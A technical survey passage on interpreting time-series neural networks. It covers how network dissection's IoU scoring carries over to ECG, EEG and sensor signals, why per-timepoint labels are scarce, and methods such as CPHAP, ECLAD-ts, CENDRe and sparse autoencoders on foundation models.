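The scoring procedure works on signals almost unchanged. A recording replaces the image, a unit's activation map is a sequence of values over time, and a per-timepoint label is a zero or one for each sample. We can then set a threshold, stretch the sequence to the length of the recording and calculate the IoU as for images, counting samples instead of pixels. For example, if a unit is active on samples 4 to 7 and the label covers samples 5 to 9, they share three samples and together cover six, so the IoU is 0.5.

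Network dissection needs labels that time series datasets usually lack. Cho and colleagues call it "not applicable to datasets without segmentation labels, such as most time series data". To avoid needing labels, they built their own method, which groups the stretches of data that activate a unit. Their objection is about the available data, not the mathematics, and by writing "most" they allow for exceptions.

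Labelling a time series differs from labelling an image because the channels of a time series may come from different sensors, while the three colour channels of a photograph show the same scene. A convolutional filter sums over all the channels, so the activation map shows when a unit is active but not which channel activated it. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2025), in *Concept Extraction for Time Series with ECLAD-ts*, made artificial recordings with one pattern in the first channel and another in the second. A method based on activation maps alone found when both patterns occurred but could not assign them to channels. Assigning them also required measuring how sensitive the network's output was to each channel. If two sensors always react at the same moment, their labels are identical and dissection cannot tell them apart.

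### Why the labels are missing

Many datasets label only the recording as a whole. PTB-XL, for example, has 21,799 electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) from 18,869 patients, labelled with diagnoses. In *Explaining deep learning for ECG using time-localized clusters*, Boubekki, Patlatzoglou and colleagues (2025) describe a ten-second recording labelled "conduction disturbance" because of three abnormal beats. Their network classified it as normal, and they do not count this as a clear mistake, since most of the recording is normal. Suppose we applied that label to all ten seconds, and the abnormal beats filled 30% of the recording. Even if a unit responded perfectly to those beats, its IoU could not exceed 0.3. Broden's scene labels cause the same problem in images.

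Labelling the parts takes scarce expertise. Almost anyone can outline a lamp in an image, but few people can find a sleep spindle, a short burst of rhythmic activity in an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. In *Expert Spindles in the Wild* (Pallanca, Bollengier and colleagues, 2026), a sleep neurophysiologist went through about 150 hours of EEG. Even with expert labels, the labelled concepts may not be the ones a network uses, as Holzapfel and colleagues point out.

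Experts also disagree. On the 15 nights that two earlier scorers had labelled, the new labels recovered 92.7% of one scorer's spindles and 73.7% of the other's. On a different set of excerpts, they recovered 81.6% of the spindles in an expert consensus. These figures measure only how many spindles were found, whereas IoU also depends on where each one starts and ends. If one expert marks a spindle as 1.2 seconds long and another marks only the middle 0.8 seconds, they agree that the spindle is there, but the IoU between their labels is 0.67. A unit that matched one expert's labels exactly would score 0.67 against the other's. Pallanca and colleagues note that automatic detectors inherit the scoring rules used to set the boundaries they learn from.

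Some concepts have no start or end to mark. It makes little sense to ask whether a single sample contains a rhythm of ten cycles per second, because each cycle lasts a tenth of a second. A trend can belong to the whole series, and a relation between channels may develop over hours. For example, *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (Yeo, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies 48-hour intensive-care records with more than 130 variables. It describes each learned concept with bell-shaped time windows, which fade in and out, and with weights that show which variables take part.

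When the concept is a frequency, researchers can remove it from the signal instead of marking it. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (2026) does this with alpha, a brain rhythm of roughly ten cycles per second. It compares the effect of filtering alpha out of the EEG with the effect of filtering out a different frequency band. Brain signals are stronger at low frequencies, so removing alpha changes the recording more than removing the comparison band, and a network might react to the size of the change alone. The study therefore weakens the larger change until the two match. For example, if removing alpha distorts a recording four times as much by the study's measure, the study applies only half of the alpha filter's effect. This can show that a network is sensitive to alpha, but it gives no mask to compare with a unit's activation map.

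### An electrocardiogram with ten heartbeats

Even with perfect labels, the 2017 settings would not suit most signals. For example, a hypothetical ten-second ECG with 500 samples per second has 5,000 samples. If it contains ten heartbeats, each with a tall spike 50 samples long, the spikes cover 500 samples, or 10% of the signal.

With the 2017 threshold, a unit is active on 0.5% of samples, or 25 samples here. If all 25 lie on spikes, the IoU is 25/500 = 0.05, barely above the cut-off of 0.04. With the 5% share that Cho and colleagues chose for their own method, the highest possible IoU is 250/500 = 0.5. The table shows the results for other shares.

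| Share of samples on which the unit is active | Highest possible IoU with the spikes | IoU if the unit and the spikes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 0.009 |
| 5% | 0.50 | 0.034 |
| 10% | 1.00 | 0.053 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.071 |

If the activation threshold is loosened so that more samples count as active, the IoU cut-off must be raised. When 0.5% of samples count as active, a unit must have 21 of its 25 active samples on spikes to reach the cut-off of 0.04. At 5%, it needs only 29 of its 250, or 12%, although chance alone would put 10% of them there. At 10%, a unit unrelated to the spikes would count as a spike detector.

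No single share of active samples suits every part of the heartbeat either. If the quiet stretch between beats covers 40% of the recording, a unit active on 0.5% of samples cannot score above 0.0125 for that stretch.

The 0.5% rule also assumes that a concept is absent from most inputs. Most images contain no lamp, but every heartbeat contains a spike. Suppose the network's pooling steps leave one position for every 16 samples, or about 312 positions per recording. A unit could then count as active at only one or two positions per recording on average, so most of the ten spikes would be missed even if the unit responded to all of them.

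A delay in a unit's activation also lowers the IoU, even if the unit detects every spike. Suppose each spike lasts 50 samples and the unit responds with a 50-sample activation that starts 25 samples late. The two overlap for 25 samples and together cover 75, so the IoU is one third. For two stretches of equal length w, shifted by s, the IoU is (w − s)/(w + s). With w = 50, a shift of ten samples gives 0.67 and a shift of 50 gives 0.

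Such shifts are likely because a unit may respond most strongly to the end of a spike, and in some forecasting networks each filter covers only past samples. They lower the score most for short concepts. By contrast, a delay of 25 samples, or a twentieth of a second, lowers the best score for a one-second event only to 0.90.

We could find the delay that gives each unit its best score, then test that delay on new recordings. The longest delay allowed should be well below the gap between neighbouring waves. Heartbeats repeat, and each spike precedes a lower wave by a fairly steady interval. If the search allowed delays that long, a unit that detects the lower wave would be mistaken for a spike detector.

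Neither the 0.5% threshold nor the 0.04 cut-off can therefore carry over from images. One option is to set each unit's threshold so that the unit is active in about the same share of samples as the concept being tested. Another is to use correlation, which needs no threshold and did better than IoU in tests by Oikarinen and colleagues. With either option, neighbouring samples are still nearly identical, so 5,000 samples contain much less evidence than 5,000 independent observations. The study of alpha rhythms accounts for this by resampling whole people to estimate uncertainty, and the same approach would suit a unit's score.

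### Where per-timepoint labels exist

Experts have produced suitable labels for a few kinds of signal:

- **Heartbeats:** *Automated and Interpretable Patient ECG Profiles for Disease Detection, Tracking, and Discovery* (2018) used two-second ECG strips in which researchers had assigned every millisecond by hand to one of six parts of the heartbeat.
- **Sleep:** The expert consensus mentioned above is called MODA. *Adapting Sleep Foundation Models for Dense Sleep Spindle Localization* (2026) used 749 excerpts from it.
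- **Speech:** TIMIT, a collection produced by Texas Instruments and MIT, marks the boundaries of every speech sound. *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (2013) trained networks on it.

| Signal | What the labels mark | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ECG strips | Six parts of the heartbeat | Two seconds per strip, 12 channels |
| Sleep EEG, MODA | Spindles | 749 excerpts of 115 seconds from 180 people, 5,342 spindles |
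| Sleep EEG, Pallanca and colleagues | Spindles | 19 whole nights, 29,819 spindles |
| Speech, TIMIT | 61 kinds of speech sound | 462 speakers for training, 50 for development and 24 for testing |

Labels from wearable sensors are coarser. The smartphone recordings that Cho and colleagues used are labelled with the activity of the person carrying the phone. A label such as "walking" can mark when somebody walked but not the individual steps, and a unit in an early layer is more likely to respond to a step.

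The main weakness of these collections for dissection is that they label too few concepts. Broden lets us compare each unit with many concepts, but the sleep labels cover only spindles. We can use them to measure how well a unit matches spindles, but not whether it matches some other rhythmic burst better. The heartbeat labels let us compare a unit with six parts of a heartbeat, but they don't include extra beats or electrical noise. A unit that responds to noise would either go unnamed or get the name of a heartbeat part.

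Each collection would also need its own settings. If a spindle lasts about one second, spindles cover roughly 6% of the MODA excerpts, and a unit active on 0.5% of samples could score at most about 0.08.

Researchers can sometimes avoid disputes over boundaries by using only the middle of an event. *Untangling in Invariant Speech Recognition* (2020) used one-second clips of audio around the midpoints of TIMIT speech sounds, with 50 examples of each of 59 sounds. Small disagreements about where a sound starts hardly move its midpoint. But with such clips we can test only whether a unit responds to a sound, not whether its activation starts and ends when the sound does.

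### Networks compared with these labels

The closest work to network dissection was on speech, two years earlier. In *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015) studied a network trained to recognise phonemes, the speech sounds that distinguish one word from another. In every layer, they found single units that were strongly selective for phonetic features, such as where and how the mouth shapes a sound. According to *Analyzing analytical methods* (2020), the 2015 study also found units selective for voicing (whether the vocal cords vibrate).

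This shows that single units in a network that processes signals can match concepts that people had already named. However, selectivity does not measure how well the stretches where a unit is active overlap with the sounds. The training task was also close to the concepts, because the network learned from phoneme labels and phonetic features distinguish phonemes. AlexNet, by contrast, learned to detect lamps without any lamp labels.

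The training labels seem to have mattered. *Analyzing Distributional Learning of Phonemic Categories in Unsupervised Deep Neural Networks* compared training on speech with and without phoneme labels, and the networks' responses became more consistent across different versions of the same phoneme only with the labels. In images, however, a generator trained without labels had units for ovens and chairs.

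Results differ for newer speech models, at least for directions. *Human-like Linguistic Biases in Neural Speech Models* (2024) examined Wav2Vec 2.0, which learns mainly from unlabelled speech, and related models. The study averaged each layer's values over each "l" and "r" in 4,000 words from TIMIT, then trained linear classifiers on these averages to tell the two sounds apart. On 2,000 new words, the classifiers were right 90% to 99% of the time. With untrained networks, they were right 62% to 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

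The figure for untrained networks is an important control because "l" and "r" already differ as sounds, and even random filters preserve some of that difference. Similarly, a unit in a time-series network could match spikes in an ECG even without training, because almost any filter reacts to a sudden jump. A fair test of what training adds would therefore also dissect an untrained copy of the network.

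Other speech studies also looked at combinations of units. Pellegrini and Mouysset (2016), in *Inferring Phonemic Classes from CNN Activation Maps Using Clustering Techniques*, grouped the activation maps of a small convolutional network for French and compared the groups with classes of phonemes. *Analyzing analytical methods* describes a model that learned to match images with spoken descriptions. A linear classifier could recover phonemes from every layer of that model, and did so best from the lower recurrent layers.

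The closest comparison for heart recordings comes from Boubekki and colleagues, who used a network trained only on diagnoses. They took its activations from the last three blocks of layers, stretched them to a common length, and grouped the timepoints into 20 clusters by the values of all the units together. They then counted the clusters that occurred in eight-millisecond segments at the key points of the heartbeat.

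Three clusters corresponded to the start, peak and end of the last wave of a normal heartbeat, and others corresponded to the spike. Three more lay mostly in the quiet stretch between beats, which accounted for 84%, 78% and 94% of their segments. This is good evidence that the network's internal values follow the parts of a heartbeat, although nobody had labelled those parts for it. But each cluster is a pattern across hundreds of units, so the result doesn't show whether any single unit matches a wave. The percentages also don't measure how much of the quiet stretch each cluster misses, and because that stretch is such a large part of the beat, they would be fairly high by chance alone.

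None of these studies calculates the IoU between single units and labelled stretches of a signal. Nobody seems to have counted the unique detectors in a time-series network either.

### Labels made by rules

A program can label far more data than experts can. Boubekki and colleagues used a software package called NeuroKit to find the spike in each heartbeat. The 2018 ECG study trained a network on its hand-labelled strips to mark all six parts in new recordings.

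Such labels are more accurate for some concepts than others. The ECG study reports that its network sometimes mislabelled noise in the quiet stretch as the small wave that starts a beat, but was unlikely to confuse the quiet stretch with the spike. Label errors would therefore lower the score of a unit that detects the small wave more than that of a unit that detects the spike. To correct some of the errors, the researchers added a model of the order in which the parts of a beat must occur. This model could introduce new errors in patients whose heartbeats don't follow the usual order.

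When a machine makes the labels, a unit can match them without detecting the intended concept. Sleep spindles are an example. *From Sleep Staging to Spindle Detection* (2025) warns that automatic detectors often find spindles in recordings of wakefulness and dreaming sleep, where real ones are biologically implausible. Users therefore usually restrict the detectors to certain sleep stages. The expert in the study by Pallanca and colleagues marked spindles without knowing the sleep stages, yet 99.0% of the marks fell in the two expected stages. A unit that matched the output of an unrestricted detector might respond to any burst of a similar rhythm. The same concern applies to the 2020 version of dissection, which uses a segmentation network to label images.

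The problem disappears when the rule defines the concept, as it does for Broden's colour labels. For signals, Liu and Xie (2026), in *TSAE*, calculate eight properties of each segment, including its slope and its volatility (how much it fluctuates), and find which one best tracks each feature that a sparse autoencoder learns from a forecasting network. Nobody can dispute a slope label as experts dispute spindles, and the rule works on any recording.

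A match with such a label is not evidence that the model uses the feature, so Liu and Xie separately measure how the forecast changes when they remove it. The eight properties are the only labels available, so a feature that responds to a particular bump may be labelled "slope" because one side of the bump is steep.

In medicine, rules can supply a rough standard for concepts that people would struggle to mark by hand. Yeo and colleagues use SOFA, a scoring system that grades organ failure from measurements such as blood tests, to check whether the measurements an explanation picks out are the clinically severe ones. A language model names their learned concepts from a summary of the patients and variables involved. Four clinicians gave the concepts average plausibility scores of 4.07 to 4.40, but a name can sound plausible without matching the times when the concept is active.

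### Synthetic signals with known patterns

Researchers can also generate the signal themselves, which gives an exact label for every sample. Holzapfel and colleagues built recordings from short patterns on a background and saved a mask showing where they had placed each pattern. They trained three network designs on each dataset, with ten random starts per design.

In one dataset, recordings of the first class contained a short pattern and recordings of the second did not. All the networks reached 100% accuracy, but the most important concept for a ResNet18 was the uninterrupted background, and the pattern mattered less. In another dataset, one class had an upward bump and the other a downward bump. An InceptionTime network relied mainly on the downward bump, because checking for one bump is enough to separate two classes.

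If we dissected the ResNet18 with only the pattern's mask, we might find few matching units and conclude that its units have no clear role. The mask marks what the researchers put into the signal, but the network had found another way to solve the task. Holzapfel and colleagues therefore treat their masks as a stand-in for the true concepts. They also gave the background its own mask. Their evidence that the network relied on the background comes from their importance score, which uses the network's sensitivity to small changes. Removing the pattern from real test recordings and restoring the background would be a more direct check.

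### Synthetic tests on foundation models

Since 2024, researchers have used similar signals to study time-series foundation models, which are trained on large collections of series so that they can work on new data with little or no further training. Two commonly studied models are the transformers Chronos, which forecasts, and MOMENT, which was trained to fill in missing stretches of a series.

Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, generated straight lines and sine waves with chosen slopes, amplitudes and periods. MOMENT divides a series into short patches. For each layer and patch, the researchers trained a linear classifier to distinguish two kinds of series, then measured how far apart the two groups were:

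separation = (μ_s − μ_c)² / (σ_s² + σ_c²)

Here μ_s and μ_c are the mean values for sine waves and straight lines, and σ_s² and σ_c² are the variances within each group. Means of 5 and 1 with variances of 2 each give 16/4 = 4.

The results show that some concepts fit a per-timepoint label poorly. The classifiers needed information from the whole series to tell sine waves from straight lines, but only the first and last patches to tell rising trends from falling ones. No particular patch revealed the amplitude, perhaps because MOMENT rescales every series before processing it.

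Rescaling may also explain the result for trends. After rescaling, a rising line always starts low and ends high, so a unit that responded to low values in the first patch would distinguish rising from falling lines perfectly. On this dataset, that unit would look the same as a trend unit. A series that starts low, jumps up halfway and stays level would tell them apart.

Wiliński and colleagues also tested whether these directions affect the output. They subtracted the median activations for straight lines from those for sine waves and added the difference to the model's activations while it processed a constant series. The output became periodic. A similar change added an upward trend, and a mixture of the two produced both. The intervention worked only when they changed all the patches, and it took about a tenth of the strength in Chronos that it did in MOMENT. This is evidence that directions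 spread over all the layers and patches affect the output, but it doesn't show that single units do.

Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025) extended the list to seven concepts in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*. They generated series with known settings, such as the slope of a trend or the size of a sudden shift in level, and trained linear models to recover the settings from each layer of Chronos and MOMENT. Trends, level shifts and the dependence of each value on the one before were easy to recover, usually by the second layer. Changes in variance were easier to recover from deeper layers. Frequencies, and sine waves with parts stretched or squeezed in time, were the hardest to recover.

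These linear models used averages over the whole series, so they show that a layer contains the information but not when any unit responds. They also did worse on series that combined two concepts. Real recordings nearly always combine several, so tests on one clean pattern at a time probably make concepts look easier to find than they are.

In *Dissecting Chronos*, Mishra (2026) named learned features individually. He trained sparse autoencoders at six points in the large version of Chronos, with 8,192 features at each point, and calculated how well each feature's activation correlated with known properties of synthetic series, such as trends, seasonal cycles and level shifts. If a feature's best correlation was above a threshold, he named the feature after that property.

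Only 17.2% of the features (8,462 of 49,152) received a name. The share ranged from 3.1% in the middle of the decoder, the part that produces the forecast, to 59.8% in the last layer of the encoder, which processes the input. In the middle of the encoder, 1,024 features received the name "upward level shift" and fewer than ten received "downward level shift". A network that detects abrupt changes should need features for both directions, so many of these features may respond to something else that the synthetic upward shifts had in common, such as a long run of high values.

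Mishra then removed features one at a time while Chronos forecast real data from electricity transformers. All 392 removals increased the forecast error, and he concludes that the model uses every feature tested. The results for the last encoder layer cast doubt on this. In the larger test on that layer, removing any one of 200 features raised the error by almost the same amount, 2.37 on average with a standard deviation of 0.03, but the error stayed at about 3.6 as he removed more of them together.

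Replacing the layer's values with the autoencoder's imperfect copy probably causes most of the increase, whichever feature is missing. This explanation fits less well in the middle of the encoder, where the increases varied much more (median 1.26, maximum 38.61). Some features there do seem to matter, although the link between their names and their effects depends on the synthetic labels.

### From a synthetic match to a real recording

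A match on synthetic data shows that a unit can respond to a pattern when little else is present. The researcher can also use synthetic data to rule out some other labels for the unit, by changing one property while holding the others fixed. But a match on synthetic data does not show that the unit responds to the same pattern in real recordings, or that the pattern is what activates it there.

The choice of inputs can create a misleading match, as it can for images. If the synthetic dataset contains lines and sine waves but no spikes, a unit that detects spikes but also responds weakly to rising lines could be labelled "upward trend".

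When a concept has a simple definition, we can check a unit's name on real data by computing the concept's label there too. If a unit responds to upward trends, its activation should rise with the slope of real series, and it should track slope more closely than level or volatility.

Concepts such as spindles need a different check. Bykov and colleagues tested a unit by stamping Chinese text onto ordinary photographs. Researchers could similarly add artificial spindles to real EEGs at known times, which would give them exact labels on a real background. The artificial spindles might still differ from natural ones in ways that affect the network's response, so researchers should compare the unit's response to them with its response to a smaller set of natural spindles marked by experts. Labelling that set would take experts hours rather than hundreds of hours.

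## What can be learned about a unit without per-timepoint labels?

Even without labels, we can collect the stretches of signal that activate a unit and look at what they have in common. Zhou and colleagues did the same with photographs in 2014. Sorting signals by eye is harder, because most people can recognise a lamp but would struggle to sort thousands of short pieces of a motion-sensor recording. Cho and colleagues therefore use a clustering algorithm to group similar stretches, and show people only the average of each group. They call each average a clustered pattern of highly activated period, or CPHAP.

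### Grouping the stretches that activate a unit

CPHAP needs a trained convolutional network and its training recordings:

1. Run the recordings through the network and find, for each unit, the threshold that 5% of its values exceed.
2. For every value above the threshold, find its receptive field and cut that stretch out of the recording.
3. Pool the stretches from all the units in a layer and sort them into 64 groups with a self-organising map.
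4. Average the stretches in each group, sample by sample, to get a typical pattern. Calculate the variance at each sample to show how much the stretches differ there.

A self-organising map is a grid, here 8 by 8, with one pattern in each cell. The patterns start as random numbers. Each stretch moves the most similar pattern closer to itself and moves that pattern's neighbours slightly closer too, so similar patterns end up side by side. Cho and colleagues tried three other clustering methods and chose the map partly for this property. The stretches that activated one second-layer unit fell into eight of the 64 cells, all close together, so the result for a single unit can be a family of related shapes.

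Cho and colleagues' main example uses accelerometer recordings, each 945 samples long, of eight simple gestures. A network with three convolutional layers classified 98.2% of the test recordings correctly. In its second layer, unit 10 responded mainly to a W shape that was common in gesture class 6, and unit 19 to a convex bump that was common in class 4. Unit 52 responded to both concave and convex shapes, and they infer that it is important for recognising class 2.

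To make that inference, the researchers counted how often each pattern activated each unit and how often each pattern occurred in each class, then multiplied the two counts and added the products over all patterns. This can link a unit to the wrong gesture. Suppose the W shape occurs 100 times in class 6 and ten times in class 1, and it activates a unit five times, always in class 1. The unit scores 5 × 100 = 500 for class 6 and 5 × 10 = 50 for class 1, although it was never active on class 6. Counting how often the unit is active in each class would avoid this error, but wouldn't show whether later layers use the unit.

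Cho and colleagues also applied CPHAP to a network with nine convolutional layers, where the patterns lengthen from 15 samples in the first layer to 91 in the last. Units in the first layer responded to sharp rises and falls, some in the fourth and fifth to a W shape, and those in the last three to slow trends. This resembles the progression from colours to objects in image networks, and part of it again follows necessarily from the growing receptive field.

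Averaging may also make the later patterns look smoother than they are, so an average pattern may not activate the unit it came from. For example, a unit might apply the filter −1, 2, −1, which responds to isolated peaks, followed by a pooling step that keeps the highest value. This unit has a value of 18 for each of the stretches 0, 9, 0, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 9, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 0, 9, 0. Their average is 0, 3, 3, 3, 0, a low plateau that gives the unit a value of only 3. Someone who saw only the average would conclude that the unit responds to plateaus. The map might put the three stretches into separate groups, and if it didn't, the high variance in the middle would be a warning.

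### A test that favours whole stretches

To check that CPHAP selects the right parts of a recording, Cho and colleagues left those parts intact, altered some of the other samples, and measured how much each unit's activations changed. They compared the results with two alternatives. One preserved the same number of samples, chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through a network and divides a value among the input samples that produced it. The other, which they call "random", preserved no samples.

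The table shows how much less the activations changed with CPHAP's stretches intact, averaged over units in the gesture network.

| Alteration | Share of the other samples altered | Compared with "random" | Compared with relevance scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced by random noise | 20% | 10.1% | 5.7% |
| Replaced by random noise | 100% | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Sign reversed | 20% | 17.3% | 4.9% |
| Sign reversed | 100% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
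| Set to zero | 20% | 20.3% | 5.9% |
| Set to zero | 100% | 21.2% | −0.4% |

Much of this advantage is built into the test. A unit's value at one position depends only on that position's receptive field, so the value cannot change if the whole field is preserved. CPHAP preserves the receptive fields of the highest 5% of values, so those values stay the same even when the rest of the recording changes. Relevance scores pick out scattered samples, so most receptive fields lose some of their content. The comparison with "random" is even weaker, because it compares preserving part of the recording with preserving none of it.

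A fairer baseline would preserve the same number of stretches, of the same lengths, at random places. Even then, CPHAP would have some advantage, because the highest activations can drop the most.

The most informative result may be that the scattered samples preserved the activations just as well as CPHAP's whole stretches did when all the other samples were set to zero. This suggests that the stretches include many samples that the units hardly use.

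The test also doesn't evaluate the clustering, since it would have given the same numbers if the map had grouped the stretches at random. To test whether a pattern activates the unit, we could insert it into recordings that lack it.

### A shape still needs a name

CPHAP returns a curve with a shaded band around it. People who looked at the curve called it a "W shape", which describes its appearance but not the hand movement that produced it. Someone who knows the sensor has to identify the movement. In a heart recording, a tall narrow peak might be a heartbeat or a knock against an electrode, and the average shape may not be enough to tell which.

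Clustering reduces the expert's work. An expert who looked at 60 stretches for each of 256 units, as workers did with images in the 2014 study, would have to look at 15,360 stretches. With CPHAP, the expert names 64 patterns for the whole layer, and each name applies to every unit that responds to that pattern. But one group could contain two different events with similar shapes, which would then share a name.

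Shape can also be the wrong basis for grouping segments. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) point out that the same flat stretch is expected after a quiet interval but surprising after a spike. Their method, ConceptTime, trains a model to forecast each next sample and places boundaries where the forecast is least accurate. It then groups the segments by how they compare with the forecast, and people can add text labels afterwards.

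On smartphone recordings of human activities, a classifier was right 87.7% of the time when it used groups based on the forecasts, and 42.7% of the time when the same segments were divided into the same number of groups by features of the raw signal's shape. Part of the gap may come from the average level of each sensor, which the forecast summaries include and which can reveal a person's posture. ConceptTime is a new classifier, so it doesn't explain the units of an existing one. But the result casts doubt on whether grouping by shape alone preserves the distinctions a network relies on.

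### When a receptive field covers most of the recording

Holzapfel and colleagues object to clustering receptive fields in deep networks because the fields can be longer than the recordings. An InceptionTime network with ten blocks, for example, has a receptive field of 343 samples. If the recordings are shorter than that, each stretch can be a whole recording, and the method groups recordings instead of the patterns inside them. They criticize MultiVISION, a 2022 method similar to CPHAP, but the objection applies equally to CPHAP.

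The problem appears even in the small gesture network. If its pooling windows do not overlap, a position in the second layer covers 102 of the 945 samples, and a position in the third covers 542. In the network that Cho and colleagues trained on activity recordings of 128 samples, a position in the third layer covers 70. So in both networks, which have only three layers, the patterns found in the last layer are longer than half the recording.

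But these lengths are upper limits. Researchers could find the part of each stretch that affects the unit by covering a few samples at a time, as Zhou and colleagues did with squares of pixels, and then cluster only that part. Holzapfel and colleagues accept that using a meaningful part of the receptive field might make MultiVISION work.

Their own method, ECLAD-ts, avoids cutting out stretches altogether. It groups individual timepoints by what happens inside the network:

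1. Choose several layers, and stretch every unit's activation map to the length of the recording.
2. At each timepoint, join the values of all these units into one list.
3. Group the lists with k-means, a standard clustering method. Each group is a "concept".
4. For each recording, mark the timepoints that belong to each group.
5. Score each concept's importance by how small changes to the marked samples would affect the gap between the class scores, separately for each input channel.

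For example, if two early units have the values 4 and 0 at one timepoint and a later unit has the value 6, the list for that timepoint is (4, 0, 6). A timepoint with the list (5, 0, 6) would probably join the same group, and one with (0, 3, 0) would not. The importance score runs from −1 to 1. A positive score means strengthening the marked signal would push the class scores further apart, and a negative score means it would bring them closer together.

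On synthetic recordings with planted patterns, ECLAD-ts marked the patterns more accurately than MultiVISION and the image method ConceptShap. In most settings, the other two methods found no concept close to a planted pattern. But Holzapfel and colleagues ran them on a single, fairly deep layer of each network, while ECLAD-ts used four or five layers. The choice of layer may explain part of ECLAD-ts's lead, especially over MultiVISION, whose stretches get longer in deeper layers.

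They also tested it on real recordings of actors drawing, pointing and lowering a prop gun, or making the same movements without one. Earlier research had identified two cues that distinguish the groups: an extra lift before the arm reaches its highest point, and an overshoot as it comes down. ECLAD-ts marked both in a network that was 96.6% accurate. Holzapfel, Posada-Moreno and Trimpe (2024), in *Concept extraction for time series with ECLAD*, tried an earlier version of the method on the same dataset. That version gave the greatest importance to the smooth curve just after the main peak.

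Another test used force measurements from a metal press, which a network classified as normal or faulty production runs. In one misclassified recording, ECLAD-ts marked a slope with the concept that usually appeared on the slopes of the other class. This suggests that the slope led to the mistake. One could test this explanation by replacing the slope with one typical of the recording's true class and checking whether the prediction changes.

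Each of these concepts is a pattern across all the chosen units, like the clusters that Boubekki and colleagues found in heart recordings. Using the marks as per-timepoint labels to calculate each unit's IoU would be circular, because the marks come from those same units. Some units would match them automatically, especially those with large values, which influence the grouping most unless rescaled first. Marks from a separately trained network would make a fairer test, though they would still have no names.

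### Marking a concept in time or in frequency

ECLAD-ts marks the timepoint at which units are active, but the part of the signal that activated them may lie some distance away. It also requires the researcher to choose the number of concepts. Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026), in *CENDRe*, address both problems. The new method starts with the same lists of values, one per timepoint, and then takes different steps:

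1. Sort the lists into many small groups, 50 in the main experiments.
2. Merge similar groups into concepts. Choose the number of concepts that best separates the groups, as measured by how much closer each group is to its own concept than to the nearest other one.
3. At each timepoint, calculate a presence score for the concept.
4. Find the input samples where a small increase would raise the presence score. These form the concept's mask.

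The presence score depends on distances between lists of values. Each distance d gives a similarity of 1/(1 + d). The score is the timepoint's similarity to its own group minus its average similarity to the other concepts' groups. If a timepoint is at a distance of 1 from its own group and 4 and 9 from two others, the similarities are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, and the score is 0.5 − 0.15 = 0.35.

In step 4, the mask in time keeps only samples where raising the value strengthens the concept. If the concept is a dip, lowering the samples at the bottom strengthens it, so the mask may mark the edges of the dip and miss the bottom.

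The same calculation can produce a mask over frequencies. A Fourier transform rewrites a signal as a sum of waves of different frequencies, and its inverse turns the waves back into the signal. Inserting both before the network doesn't change its output, but it lets the researcher calculate which frequencies would raise the presence score if they were stronger. This suits concepts such as rhythms, which are hard to mark at particular timepoints.

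Holzapfel and colleagues tested CENDRe on three network designs, training each one 11 times. When the classes differed by a planted shape, such as a square or a triangle, CENDRe's masks overlapped the shape slightly less than those of ECLAD-ts, but it gave more of the total importance to concepts that lay on the shapes. On squares, it marked the corners most strongly, and the researchers suggest that the networks relied on only part of each shape. If so, a mask that covers the whole square overlaps the shape more but shows less accurately which part the network used.

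When the classes differed by frequency, the time masks showed no recognisable pattern, while the frequency masks concentrated on the planted bands. None of the other methods can produce frequency masks, so these results could not be compared with theirs.

The random seed mattered much more than the settings. It explained 70% of the variation in how well the masks matched the planted patterns, while the number of small groups explained 2%. The concepts found in one run may therefore differ considerably from those found in the next, so researchers should repeat the analysis before drawing conclusions about a type of network.

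The main example with real data uses vibration recordings from healthy bearings and bearings with faults in three places. One concept corresponded to a sharp peak at about 2,000 Hz in one sensor, and two others to bands around 800 to 1,000 Hz. Each concept occurred almost entirely in one class. These bands are easier to interpret than an unnamed curve because engineers already know which frequencies different faults produce. But an engineer still has to match the bands to the faults, and the importance scores rely on small changes to the signal. Filtering out the band near 2,000 Hz would show more directly whether the network needs it to recognise the fault.

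### Directions learned from labelled time windows

The methods so far find patterns first and name them later, whereas concept activation vectors start with a named concept. A researcher collects examples with and without the concept, then finds the direction in a layer that best separates the two groups. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, adapted this approach to signals by labelling windows of time instead of every timepoint.

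The researchers studied a recurrent network, which carries information forward by updating its internal values at each step. Its input was hospital records in one-hour steps, with 70,770 variables, and it predicted whether a patient would have an acute kidney injury within 48 hours. The researchers used simple rules to choose the windows. For the concept "kidney injury", for example, they took the 24 hours before a recorded injury and compared them with windows from patients without an injury. They matched the two groups for age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics, because the direction might otherwise reflect those differences.

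A linear classifier can find some difference between almost any two small groups, so the researchers used a permutation test. They shuffled the concept labels 1,000 times, trained a classifier after each shuffle, and checked whether the classifier trained on the real labels did better than the others on every measure, at the 5% level. They then calculated whether moving the network's activations in the concept's direction would raise the predicted risk.

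| Concept | Does the classifier beat shuffled labels? | Effect on the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | Yes, with high accuracy | Positive |
| Anti-inflammatory painkillers, which can harm the kidneys | Yes, with lower accuracy | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics, as a sign of infection | Yes, with 61% to 65% accuracy | Some influence |
| Sex | No, with 47% to 59% accuracy | Not reported |

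The first row is a check on the method, since the network was trained to predict kidney injury. The antibiotics result is significant, but the classifier was right on fewer than two windows in three, so the direction is at best a rough sign of the concept. The result for sex doesn't show that the network ignores a patient's sex. Mincu and colleagues note that they may have chosen the wrong time window or too varied a group of patients.

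To follow a concept over time, they compare the change in a layer's values over the previous 24 hours with the concept's direction. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two, so it is 1 if the values moved exactly in that direction and 0 if they moved at right angles to it. For example, if the direction is (0.6, 0.8), a change of (3, 4) gives a score of 1 and a change of (4, −3) gives 0. In one patient, the score for kidney injury began to rise about 48 hours before the injury became moderately severe.

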